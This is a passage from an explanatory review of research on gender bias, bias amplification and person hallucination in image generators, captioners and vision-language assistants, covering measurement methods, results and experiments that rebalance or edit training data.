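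In another test, they covered both the person and the object most associated with that person's gender. The score for Oscar, one of the strongest captioners, fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still far above 25. They concluded that the language side of the model produces much of the bias. But the rest of the scene was still visible, and Meister and colleagues' classifier could often tell pictures of men from pictures of women even when the people were covered.

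### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its data?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a generator trained to reproduce its data should exaggerate them. They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw people in 62 occupations, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", with 500 images for each occupation and prompt. For comparison, they took training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Their measure is how much further the output is from an even split:

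amplification = |women's share of the output − 50| − |women's share of the training images − 50|

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" found that Stable Diffusion's images of people in different jobs were more skewed by gender than its training images, by an average of 12.57 percentage points. The paper argues that most of this gap comes from comparing the output with the wrong training images. Nearly 60% of the training captions state the person's gender, and they do so more often when that gender is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The prompts used to generate images never state gender, so training images whose captions do are a poor comparison.

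Suppose that 25 of 100 training images of mechanics show women. At those rates, 8 women and about 52 men have captions that leave gender out, so women are only 13% of that group. A generator that draws 13% women when asked for "a mechanic" would be reproducing the share in training images with such captions, even though it seems to have halved women's share.

Captions and prompts can also differ in what a word refers to. Some training captions with the word "president" refer to presidents of companies and local associations, while the prompt mostly produces images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried selecting the captions whose wording was closest to the prompt.

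| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

The fourth row is the best test of the argument. About a third of the original amplification remains unexplained there, but the amount depends heavily on the prompt, ranging from 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.7 for "A portrait photo of".

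The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The 0.68 figure includes captions that state the gender, and the model follows those 98% of the time. Even captions without gender words often contain hints such as a beard or a type of clothing, and the model may have memorised some of the images paired with them. Seshadri and colleagues treat this test as a lower bound.

Their argument soundly explains how the model came to draw so few women. It matters less to someone who types "a mechanic" and gets 13% women from a model trained on a collection with 25%. The argument also affects comparisons like the word-by-word one with LAION-400M, which counted captions that state gender along with the rest. In such comparisons, the slope of the line can suggest amplification even if the generator's output matches the data for captions that resemble its prompts.

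### How the settings change the output

Some of the remaining amplification may come from the settings people use to generate images. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) varied only these settings and kept the trained models fixed.

The most important cause is guidance, which makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. In the surfing collection, the odds that a picture shows a man are 1.5 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 for pictures of surfing, so the word "surfing" multiplies the odds by 2.67. In an idealised version of guidance, which real generators follow only roughly, each extra unit multiplies the odds by 2.67 again. One extra unit would raise men's share from 80% to 91%, and two would raise it to 97%.

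Roos and colleagues tested guidance on coloured digits and on a set of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The output was less skewed than the data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance.

The number of denoising steps also affected the skew. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in its images rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Image quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing. The study did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the skew can change with the number of steps, but not whether the model amplifies the skew in its data.

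These results make it hard to say how skewed a generator is without giving its settings, and harder to choose an outcome in advance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that matching women's share of the training data to a target is not enough to make a generator hit that target, and that no existing training method does so.

### Newer models

Recent studies often use "amplification" to mean a gap between a model's output and the real world. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. In version 1.5, women's share of the images averaged 27 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. The average gap was 31 points in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The training images may already have shown too few women, so these gaps don't measure how much skew the models added. Seshadri and colleagues could compare generated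 images with training images only because Stable Diffusion's early training data were public.

If the majority-guess explanation is right, models that describe images should rarely get gender wrong when it is visible or they can avoid mentioning it, and often get it wrong when they have to guess. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six vision-language models on COCO images. The error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points in every model, compared with 30 points for the captioner that Burns and colleagues tested in 2018. A caption with no gendered word counted as correct.

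When the same models had to choose between "his" and "her" for a worker pictured with another person, the gaps were much larger. One model's error rate was 45 points higher for women, but another's was 36 points higher for men. A surplus of men in the data can't explain the second result.

A forced guess can also go against the majority in an occupation. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models computer-generated pictures of workers with no visible sign of gender. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe the pictures. When asked to guess, each of the four labeled between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers as men, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The models may guess the majority gender among people in general when they can't see a face, or the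 figures may look slightly masculine in ways the human checker missed.

### Training on generated images

A small amplification could grow if models train on each other's output. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) points out that developers increasingly use synthetic images as training data. If a generator trained on images of 80% men produces images of 85% men, a second generator trained on those images starts from 85%.

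*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports an experiment with repeated training on synthetic medical images. Men were 53% of the patients in the real images. Their share reached 70% by the fourth generation, and the range of ages narrowed sharply. If the growth was steady, the ratio of men to women rose by only about a fifth each time, which would be easy to miss in a single generation.

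The experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary practice, because each generation of the model was trained on the previous one's output. A web crawl mixes generated pictures with new photographs, which should slow the growth of the skew. The skew could also grow towards women if a collection started with slightly more women than men.

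## Models that describe people who are not in the picture

More than half of COCO's training images show a person, and the makers of some other collections required one in every image. A model trained on such images might learn that pictures usually contain people, and so describe people in pictures that have none. Vision-language models do mention absent people much more often than human writers do. It is less clear that the high share of training images with people is the cause.

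### Removing one object at a time

The first evidence was indirect and came from a study of which objects matter most to a description of a scene. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) introduces Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS), a method that removes one object from a photograph and measures how far the descriptions change.

The study started with 307 photographs of everyday scenes. An image generator erased one object at a time and filled in the background, which produced 1,306 edited pictures. 227 participants wrote one-sentence descriptions, about ten for each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Nineteen models described each picture five times. People and models were both asked to give their "best guess of what might be happening" and leave out objects that don't help to explain the scene.

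Software turned each description into a vector, and the researchers scored each object by how much its removal changed the descriptions:

importance = 1 − average cosine similarity between descriptions with and without the object

In one scene, erasing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to a pile of trash, so the rod got a high score. Models could often use the surrounding objects to infer what was missing, and their descriptions changed less.

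Two groups of participants agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. The models' descriptions depended more than people's on an object's size, closeness to the centre and visual contrast, and less on whether the object was a person. These differences mostly remained when the researchers erased the objects with another program or compared the sentences with other software.

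Models that relied more on size also tended to agree less with people (a correlation of −0.61). The weaker reaction to people did not predict agreement (−0.15, well within chance), so it probably explains little of the overall disagreement.

The size of that weaker reaction is also uncertain, because the comparison used ten human descriptions per picture but only five from each model. Averaging more descriptions removes more of the chance variation in wording, so any real pattern looks stronger. In the human descriptions, the correlation between an object's importance and its being a person was 0.357. In a follow-up study, the same researchers recalculated it with one description per picture, and it fell to 0.237. Seven of the eight models they give figures for had a higher correlation than that. This second comparison probably favours the models, since each human description came from a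 different writer.

Wen and colleagues thought the reaction might be weaker because models describe people who aren't there, or because they mention people less often than human writers do.

### Captions of scenes without people

The follow-up, *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026), supports the first of these. It used the same pictures, of which 664 had no visible person. Of those, 562 had never contained one, and the image generator had erased the only person from the other 102. Each of 22 openly available models wrote one caption per picture.

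On average, the models mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions for person-free scenes, compared with 12.5% for human writers. The rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models. Three leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, each mentioned a person in more than half of these captions. When a picture did show people, the models mentioned them about as often as human writers did.

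Person attribution is a caption's mention of a person as present or acting, whether or not one is visible. One model captioned a scene with no people in it "A person is working on their laptop in a dimly lit room." This wording is typical, since four in five attributions began with "person" or "someone". When a model mentioned a person and most human writers did not, the model described the person as doing something 89% of the time.

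A description can mention people without claiming that they are in the picture. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) gives the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which correctly describes an empty bench. The study found that two standard measures of invented objects counted about half of such mentions as errors.

Madinei and colleagues used a language model to separate claims that a person was present from other mentions of people. Averaged over their 22 models, about 34% of captions made such a claim, compared with 6.5% of human captions. The models therefore made these claims about five times as often as human writers, and mentioned people in general about four times as often. Madinei and colleagues counted hedged wording such as "a person is likely" as a claim, but Hsu and colleagues do not.

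Human writers usually had a reason to mention a person. The researchers picked the most typical human caption for each of the 664 pictures, and 39 of these captions mentioned a person. In 16 of the 39 pictures, a person or body part was visible after all, such as a hand holding a cup. In 11, the words referred to a photograph or figurine, or were part of a name like "lifeguard station". Only nine captions inferred an absent person from things like a child's tricycle. The other three were detection errors.

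The models' captions depended much more on what was in the scene. Among pictures that had never contained a person, the models mentioned a person in 73% of scenes with tools, 64% with electronic devices and 58% with tableware, but in only 31% with plants and 23% with animals. The rate for human-written captions stayed near 13% across these categories. Erasing one object that people use lowered the rate in 18 of the 22 models, and the average drop across all 22 was 3.4 percentage points.

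### What judges preferred

Madinei and colleagues also tested whether readers mind captions that mention people who aren't in the picture. They showed 46 people a picture with two captions of equal length, one by a human writer and one by Qwen3-VL-8B, and asked which described it better. For pictures without people, the judges chose the model's caption 34.5% of the time when neither caption mentioned a person, and 20.2% of the time when only the model's caption did. They mainly penalized captions that explicitly claimed a person was present. They chose captions that only implied a person 33% of the time, almost as often as captions with no person at all.

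Eight models given the same question penalised these captions even more. Gemma-4-12B, for example, chose the Qwen caption in 26% of cases when neither caption mentioned a person and in 1% when only the Qwen caption did. Models therefore tend to reject this kind of caption when they judge captions, even though they also write it.

The researchers used this to build a training set called NOBODY. The eight models captioned photographs without people from V3Det, a large labelled collection. Whenever a caption mentioned a person, the model was told to write another without mentioning people, and then judged the two captions. The researchers kept a pair only if the model reached the same verdict with the captions in either order.

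The final set has 5,844 pairs. A quarter come from photographs that do show people, and in most of these the preferred caption mentions the people. Without these pairs, a model might learn to leave visible people out.

Training on the pairs made the preferred captions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The average rate of mentioning people in scenes without any fell from 48.8% to about 10%, slightly below the human rate. Mentions of visible people fell by only 1.2 points. Fourteen of the models were not used to make the pairs, and they improved about as much as the others. In a separate test with Qwen3-VL-8B, each of the 20 human judges preferred its new captions on average.

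### How the two results fit together

If a model writes "someone is working at a desk" whether or not anyone is there, its caption will change very little when an editor erases the worker. In the 102 pictures from which the only person had been erased, the 22 models still mentioned a person in about 41% of captions, compared with 15% for human writers.

The training gives stronger evidence. After the models learned to stop mentioning absent people, erasing a person changed their captions more, relative to erasing other objects, than it had before. This was true in all 22 cases. Mentioning absent people can't fully explain the results, though, because even before training the models left the erased person out of more than half of the captions.

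### Pictures matter more than the prompt

The 48.8% figure does not apply to photographs in general. On 400 other person-free photographs from V3Det, the same models with the same prompt mentioned a person in 13.1% of captions before training and 2.6% afterwards. The difference between 48.8% and 13.1% must therefore come from the photographs. Many V3Det photographs show a single object close up, while Wen and colleagues chose scenes with several objects. Nobody collected human captions for these V3Det photographs, so it is unclear whether 13.1% is high.

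Human writers and models were both asked what "might be happening", which seems to invite them to imagine someone doing something. Changing the request made little difference in the one model that Madinei and colleagues tested this way. Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a person in 64.8% of person-free scenes with the original prompt, 58.1% with "Describe this image" and 66.3% when asked for detail. Adding an instruction not to mention people or animals unless they were visible lowered the rate only to 45.2%.

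Unlike the models, the human participants read three sample descriptions before they started. If the samples described only what was visible, they may have lowered the human rate.

### Did the models learn this from pictures of people?

Neither study tested what causes this behaviour. Wen and colleagues suggest that training photographs with large, central subjects could explain the models' reliance on size, but they leave open what causes the difference over people. In their appendices, Madinei and colleagues vary the prompts, the judging question and their own training settings, but not the models' original training data.

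They do suggest one possible cause, a large amount of egocentric footage, which comes from cameras that people wear. Such footage may show only the wearer's hands, or nothing of the wearer, while the accompanying text describes what the wearer is doing. Training on it could lead a model to mention someone who isn't visible, even if the dataset had a low share of images showing a whole person.

The overall share of training images that contain people is, on its own, a poor explanation for the pattern across scenes. A model that had learned only that most pictures contain people should add them to scenes with animals about as often as to scenes with tools. An association between people and particular objects explains the pattern better. In COCO, for example, people appear much more often with cake than with broccoli. If models learned from such differences, they should add people more often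 to scenes with objects that more often appear alongside people in the training images. Neither study tested this.

There is some evidence for this kind of learning with objects in general. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 500 COCO training images, each with one object covered by a black patch. When asked whether the covered object was there, most of the models correctly answered "no" less than 70% of the time.

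Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on a model's internal signals. Even at the last layer before the output, these classifiers were about 95% accurate at detecting whether the object was visible, compared with 81% for the model's own answers. The final step, which turns the signals into words, also gave higher scores to absent objects that often appear with the visible ones, such as a television when the picture showed a remote control.

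The model's internal signals therefore contained the right information, but its answers partly depended on which objects usually appear together. A weakness of the test is that a black patch shows that something is hidden, so guessing that the covered object is still there isn't unreasonable. The person-free scenes had no patch to suggest a hidden person.

Language habits could produce the same associations without any pictures. People usually write about laptops and frying pans when someone is using them, so a language model could learn from text alone that a laptop on a desk goes with "someone is working". Several findings show that models can answer questions about images without relying on the image:

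- *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier research in which models gave confident and often correct answers to questions about images they had not received.
- In an example from *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), researchers asked seven models which of four things was visible in a missing image. Four of the models chose "a person's arm". This was a single question, so it is only an anecdote.
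- *VOPE* (2025) examined a model that had been asked to imagine things beyond the picture. When it produced the word "people", it gave relatively little weight to the image and relied mainly on the text it had already written.

NOBODY suppressed the habit by training only the language part of each model and leaving the image encoder fixed. This doesn't show that the habit came from language, because the language part also learned from image-text pairs when the model's makers built it, and the habit could have come from those pairs.

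*PASS* (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021) directly changed the share of training images that show people, by training image models on 1.4 million Flickr photographs without people. After further training on COCO, these models found and outlined objects about as well as models that had started from ImageNet, within about one percentage point. They were also about as good at detecting human poses. The models wrote no captions, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller share of such images would make models describe absent people less often.

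### An experiment that could separate the causes

A direct test would train several captioning models from the same image encoder and language model. Each would get the same number of image-text pairs and the same mix of objects, but people would appear in 20% of the images for one model and 80% for another. The captions would have to be similar in style, because NOBODY shows that a few thousand examples are enough to change how often a model mentions absent people. All the models would then describe the same set of scenes without people.

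If the share of training images with people matters in itself, the 80% model should mention absent people more often in every kind of scene. To test for associations, the researchers could remove people only from the training images with laptops and add people elsewhere to keep the overall share the same. Captions of empty desks should then change more than captions of empty kitchens. To test the egocentric explanation, they could keep the images fixed and change only how many captions mention someone out of view. If mentions of absent people come mainly from the language model's earlier training on text, none of these changes should make much difference.

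Another test needs no training. Researchers could give a language model a written list of the objects in each person-free scene, with no image, and ask what might be happening. If its answers included people about as often as those of the vision-language models, and for the same objects, text alone would be enough to explain the pattern. A much lower rate would suggest that the image-text pairs had contributed to it.

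## Whether the bias survives in captioning systems and chat assistants

Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of training dataset predicts how biased a CLIP-type encoder is. But most people use such an encoder only as part of a captioning system or chat assistant, after developers have joined it to a language model and trained the combination further.

The connector, the small part that joins the image encoder to the language model, can pass on a bias from the encoder or lose it. Training on example requests and answers can add a bias, for instance if the answers describe women's looks more often than men's. Many developers also use preference training, in which people or another model compare answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. This can hide a bias by teaching the system to avoid certain answers.

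### Ten systems built on different encoders

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether a more biased encoder produces a more biased finished system. They measured bias in 29 publicly released CLIP models in two ways:

- For unequal performance, they checked how often the right caption was among a model's top five choices for each group's images in PHASE and COCO.
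- For skewed association, they retrieved the 1,000 faces closest to a neutral description, such as "a smart person", and compared each group's share with its share of the whole face collection.

They then picked ten encoders with similar overall accuracy and attached each to the same language model, Phi-3. They trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model, using the same captions, questions and instructions each time. To measure bias in the finished systems, they compared the quality of answers and captions between groups. They also used directional bias amplification and LIC, the measure based on guessing gender from captions.

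Across the different measures and attributes, there were 28 correlations between encoder bias and system bias. Most were weak, and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, between the encoders' ethnicity bias and the finished systems' skin-tone bias.

Ten systems are too few to rule out a moderate link. With ten data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more often than it would detect it. The correlation also depends only on differences between the encoders. If all ten encoders passed on the same association between women and nursing, every finished system would be biased, but the correlation could still be zero.

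Ramos and colleagues think the link is weak because every connector must produce output that the same language model can use, which makes the systems converge. For each system, they listed how similar every pair of PHASE images was and compared the lists. The average similarity between lists rose from 0.940 for the encoders alone to 0.994 after the connectors. But two lists of uniformly high numbers also score close to 1 on this measure, so part of the rise could come from the connectors making all images look more alike. And if the systems did converge, they could have converged on a shared bias.

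Picking a less biased CLIP model did not reliably give a less biased captioner under this recipe. The researchers conclude more broadly that an encoder's bias is largely irrelevant to the finished system, but their results support only the narrower claim.

### Why the answer depends on the images and the task

An encoder's gender bias can vary widely between different kinds of images in the same collection. Ramos and colleagues sorted the PHASE images into clusters and recalculated each encoder's bias within five of them. Bias on the whole collection correlated with bias on watermarked photographs (0.59), but essentially not with bias on pictures of sports (−0.01) or guitars (−0.12). The encoder with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest on guitar pictures. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so noise probably explains part of the difference between cluster and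 overall scores. Still, an encoder's overall score would be of little help to someone choosing one for a sports archive.

Whether encoder bias carries over also depends on the task. Image search can use CLIP directly, with no connector or language model to change its associations. *From Global to Local* contrasts its result with that of *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025), which found that encoder bias does affect such searches.

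An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, measured the skew in such searches by having a CLIP model search 10,954 cropped faces for people in 41 occupations. The average skew in the top 1,000 results was equivalent to one gender making up roughly 70% of them. A person's job can barely be inferred from their face, so most of this skew must come from the model's associations.

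### Skewed examples in a prompt

A collection can also affect a finished model without further training. Users often put a few examples in a prompt to show the model what they want. Xiang and colleagues gave six vision-language models up to eight example images with captions or sentences. The images showed only men, only women or a mix.

The examples biased the models towards the gender shown. For workers pictured alone, the MiniCPM model's error rate in choosing between "his" and "her" was initially 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples of women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. For workers pictured with another person, the Qwen-VL model chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after examples of men and 9.7% after examples of women. Some of this may be repetition, since a model given eight examples containing "his" is likely to produce the word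 again.

The effect on captions was much smaller. The error rate for women in COCO images differed by at most about 1.5 points between male-only and female-only examples. Answers to ordinary questions hardly changed, probably because few needed a gendered word.

Developers often choose examples automatically by finding images similar to the new one. The pool in this study came from COCO, which shows more men than women, so the automatic methods mostly picked images of men. For one model, these examples produced slightly more male bias than examples showing only men. Balancing the pool removed part of the effect. The standard caption-quality scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the bias.

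### When models decline to answer

Early tests of chat assistants used direct questions about the person in a photograph. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) asked 22 open models about personality traits, skills and occupations, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the options. Every model treated men and women significantly differently on more than 65% of the traits. The models attributed traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" more often to men. They chose "unsure" only 9% to 31% of the time on average, depending on the model family, although a photograph can't show whether someone is arrogant.

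Newer models often avoid such questions. At Nvidia, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 prompts from each of four bias tests, including the 2024 one, which they call VLA-gender. They counted both refusals and answers such as "unsure":

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B |
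|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 94% | 63% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 90% | 71% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 35% | 61% |

"Unsure" is usually the right answer to these questions, so the high rates of this answer are partly desirable, but they leave few answers for measuring bias. GPT-5 gave about nine usable answers to the 300 VLA-gender prompts, and those nine may not be representative.

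A model can also learn to decline to guess a person's gender without losing the association. In an invented example, a model gives "woman" a probability of 80% and "man" 20% for a blurred figure in a hospital. After preference training, it gives "I can't tell" 98%, "woman" 1.6% and "man" 0.4%. It now almost always declines, but "woman" is still four times as likely as "man". If a user insists on a guess, the probability of "woman" can return to 80%. Researchers can read such probabilities directly in open models, but companies generally don't provide them for closed ones.

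Studies of text-only language models have found associations that remain after this kind of training:

- In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), models refused only 9.7% of sentence-completion tasks, and their stereotype score was 0.815, where 0.5 means no bias. On a task that looked more like a bias test, the score was 0.537, and the models often added a warning.
- *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that alignment training cut Llama 3 models' agreement with openly racist statements to almost 0%, but made their word associations more biased. The researchers think the trained models often failed to register that race was involved, and so did not suppress the stereotype.

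Refusals can treat groups differently. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* that language models refused reports from people described by some protected traits more often than others, which discarded useful information about those groups. Telling the models to be careful raised the refusal rate and made the results worse.

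### A test that gives the model nothing to refuse

To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues attached a photo of a face with the note "I've attached my photo" and asked for a story about an imaginary person, including the character's job, education and finances. None of the models they checked refused. They then used another language model to extract these details and compared them by the user's apparent gender or race.

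GPT-4o's stories had more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female users. The gender score ranges from 0, when each detail is equally common for both genders, to 100, when each appears with only one. GPT-5 scored 14.5, equivalent to an average split of about 57 to 43. InternVL3.5-14B scored highest of the 20 models, at 48, or about 74 to 26. The four closed models had lower average bias than the 16 open ones, but newer models have since replaced all four.

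Even an unbiased model would score above zero by chance. For example, a job that appears in only one story is linked to only one gender. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for showing that every model is biased, and even the comparison could depend on how varied each model's stories are.

Results on the story task also did not predict results on two other tasks, explaining technical terms and answering exam questions. Correlations between tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, so a low score on one task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

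### Associations inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that four models mostly guessed "male" for workers of no visible gender. They also looked for associations that don't appear in the answers, by comparing a model's internal activations for each patch of the image with its representations of words such as "mother" and "father".

For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the activations leaned female in the middle layers, then moved back towards neutral or male near the output. For firefighters and construction workers, they leaned male throughout. The female lean is itself a stereotype, since nothing in these pictures revealed the worker's gender. The models' answers seem to reflect a different stereotype, that a worker is a man by default.

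To test whether the model's internal gender lean affected its answers, the researchers removed a "gender direction" from the image activations in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL. When the model was forced to guess a gender, the share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, with 20 images per occupation. In a second experiment on three other sets of 30 images, adding a female direction raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the middle-layer signal influences the answer.

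It is less clear that the later fading causes the male guesses. By the last layers, the model may already have moved the information it needs from the image patches to the words it is processing. Adding the female direction in those layers did not change the answers, although an addition of the same size is proportionally smaller there.

The version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed the same fading, but to a lesser degree. Instruction training therefore seems to have strengthened the fading rather than created it.

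These internal associations could affect image search. In a preliminary test, the nearest matches for the ambiguous florists and preschool teachers were 70% to 80% women, although the models mostly called florists male when forced to guess. A search tool built on these activations could therefore be skewed in the opposite direction from the chat answers. But the women in the reference pictures were indoors and the men outdoors, so the matches may partly reflect the setting.

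### Images or language?

To give a biased answer about a photograph, a model has to detect the person's apparent gender and associate that gender with a job or trait. The association could be in the image encoder, the language model or both.

An and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations, which it breaks into separate features, and found features that were active for nearly everyone in one group but not in the others. Switching off the strongest ones in the chat model InternVL2 cut by 40% to 50% the share of questions on which its answers differed by gender. The encoder's features clearly affect the finished system. But a model that gets less information about gender from its encoder will treat men and women more alike wherever the stereotype is stored, so the result doesn't show where that is.

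Two studies from Ocean University of China suggest that language processing contributes to the bias. In the first, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a photograph showed, for example, a male nurse, then swapped "male" for "female". They replaced the activations in one layer at a time with a blend of those from the two versions of the question. Replacing activations in the language layers generally changed the answer most.

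This design favours attributing the bias to the language side, because it changes a word in the question but not the photograph. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the models tested, the image encoder never receives the question, so its activations should be identical for both wordings. The study nevertheless attributes about a third of the effect in the smaller model to the encoder's layers, which suggests a problem with the measurement. The layer-by-layer results were also poor predictors of how much weakening a layer would change the bias score. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the score, and the correlation across six layers was only 0.33.

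The second study, *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), adjusted the models' attention to make them rely more on the image. LLaVA's score on COCO rose from 0.67 to almost 1, where 1 is best. This fits the idea that learned language patterns cause many gender errors. But the score excludes answers that mention no gender, so it could also have risen because the model mentioned gender less often. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the printed formula gives a correct answer 0, which conflicts with the results table.

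Hirota and colleagues made a simpler comparison using stories. When they gave the text-only Qwen2.5-7B the introduction "Hi! I'm a woman" or the equivalent for a man, it had a gender score of 21.4. When they gave the related vision-language model a photograph instead, it scored 27.3. Much of the bias can therefore arise without images. For example, if a model gives its character the user's gender, associations learned from text could determine the character's job. The increase of about six points could come from training on images, or from the difference between a photograph and a written introduction.

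None of these studies attached one fixed encoder to several language models, the reverse of Ramos and colleagues' experiment. If bias changed more between language models than it had between encoders, that would be much clearer evidence that the language side dominates.

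## What happens when the data are changed

Most of the evidence on bias transfer compares existing models, which differ in more than their training data. A stronger test is to change only the training data, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. If the bias gets weaker, the change to the data is also a possible remedy.

### Equal counts in COCO

An obvious change is to train a model on equal numbers of images of men and women. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) first trained a classifier to name the objects in COCO photographs, but not to predict gender. They then removed photographs until every object appeared about equally often with men and with women, and trained again.

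A second classifier tested for remaining bias by predicting the gender of the person in each photograph, first from the true list of objects and then from the first classifier's output. Half the people were women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training photographs | Men | Women | Gender guessed from true objects | Gender guessed from the model's output | Accuracy at naming objects (mAP) |
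|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2 |
| At most 2 to 1 for any object | 8,885 | 6,588 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 56.2 |
| About equal for every object | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 48.2 |

After full balancing, gender could hardly be predicted from the true objects, but it could still be predicted from the model's output. In imSitu, the collection of images labelled with activities, balancing only slightly reduced how often gender could be correctly predicted from the output, from 76.9% to 74.8%.

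The likely reason is that researchers can balance only what has a label, and COCO labels just 80 kinds of object. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking. If many of the cooking pictures include unlabelled children, the model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. Children appear with women more often than with men across the dataset, so the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

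Wang and colleagues concluded that balancing the data had not reduced bias amplification, which stayed at about ten points in COCO. They calculated it by adding random errors to the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model's predictions, then comparing how well a second classifier could predict gender from each. Part of the ten points may come from the method, because the second classifier received a graded score for each object from the model but only a yes or no from the true labels.

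In COCO, the model's output became less revealing. Most of that improvement came from the milder 2 to 1 limit, which lowered accuracy by two points. Full balancing lowered accuracy by ten points, largely because it discarded nearly three-quarters of the photographs.

The researchers had more success when they changed the training itself. They penalised the model whenever another network could predict gender from its internal representations, which cut amplification by more than half in both datasets. Meister and colleagues later found that methods for removing gender take out more information from the scene than from the person.

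### Putting a different person in the same scene

Editing a dataset can balance unlabelled surroundings without discarding any data. With text, the edit can be as simple as changing pronouns. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes swapping the gendered pronouns in documents that mention a profession, then retraining a language model on the edited text.

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to paint over the largest person in each COCO photograph, making one version with a man and another with a woman. Each setting, such as a kitchen or sports field, then appeared equally often with both genders, as did any unlabelled children in it.

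Image generators also produce stereotypes, such as showing women in brighter clothes. The team therefore made 30 versions per gender and selected the one that best fitted the prompt and preserved the original objects and colours. One of the selection checks used CLIP, so it could have introduced some of CLIP's bias.

These are the results for one of the three image classifiers they trained, tested on real photographs:

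| Training data | Accuracy (mAP) | Imbalance in gender guesses with the person hidden | Extra gender information in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 to 1 | 13.4 |
| Repeating photographs to balance objects | 62.6 | 3.8 to 1 | 9.7 |
| Removing photographs to balance objects | 58.3 | 2.0 to 1 | 12.2 |
| Original and edited photographs | 66.9 | 4.6 to 1 | 8.1 |
| Edited photographs only | 66.0 | 1.1 to 1 | 7.5 |

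The third column shows how lopsided the model's guesses were when it was given only the surroundings. A ratio near 1 does not prove that the model ignored the surroundings, because guessing "man" for every skateboard and "woman" for every handbag could also give equal totals. The last column is better evidence. It measures how much more the model's output reveals about gender than the true labels do, and it fell by nearly half.

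This is strong evidence that the original photographs caused part of the bias, since the edited ones kept the same scenes. Despite the loss of realism, accuracy fell by less than one point in all three classifiers. Bias amplification also fell in captioning models. Scores on LIC, the caption-based measure of it, dropped from 4.7 to 0.5 in one model and from 4.7 to 2.5 in another.

Mixing original and edited photographs worked less well, possibly because the mixture contains a new shortcut. If most of the skateboarders in COCO are men, most of the women on skateboards in the mixture are generated. A model that can detect generated people could still learn that a real photograph of a skateboard usually shows a man.

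### Retraining CLIP on balanced data

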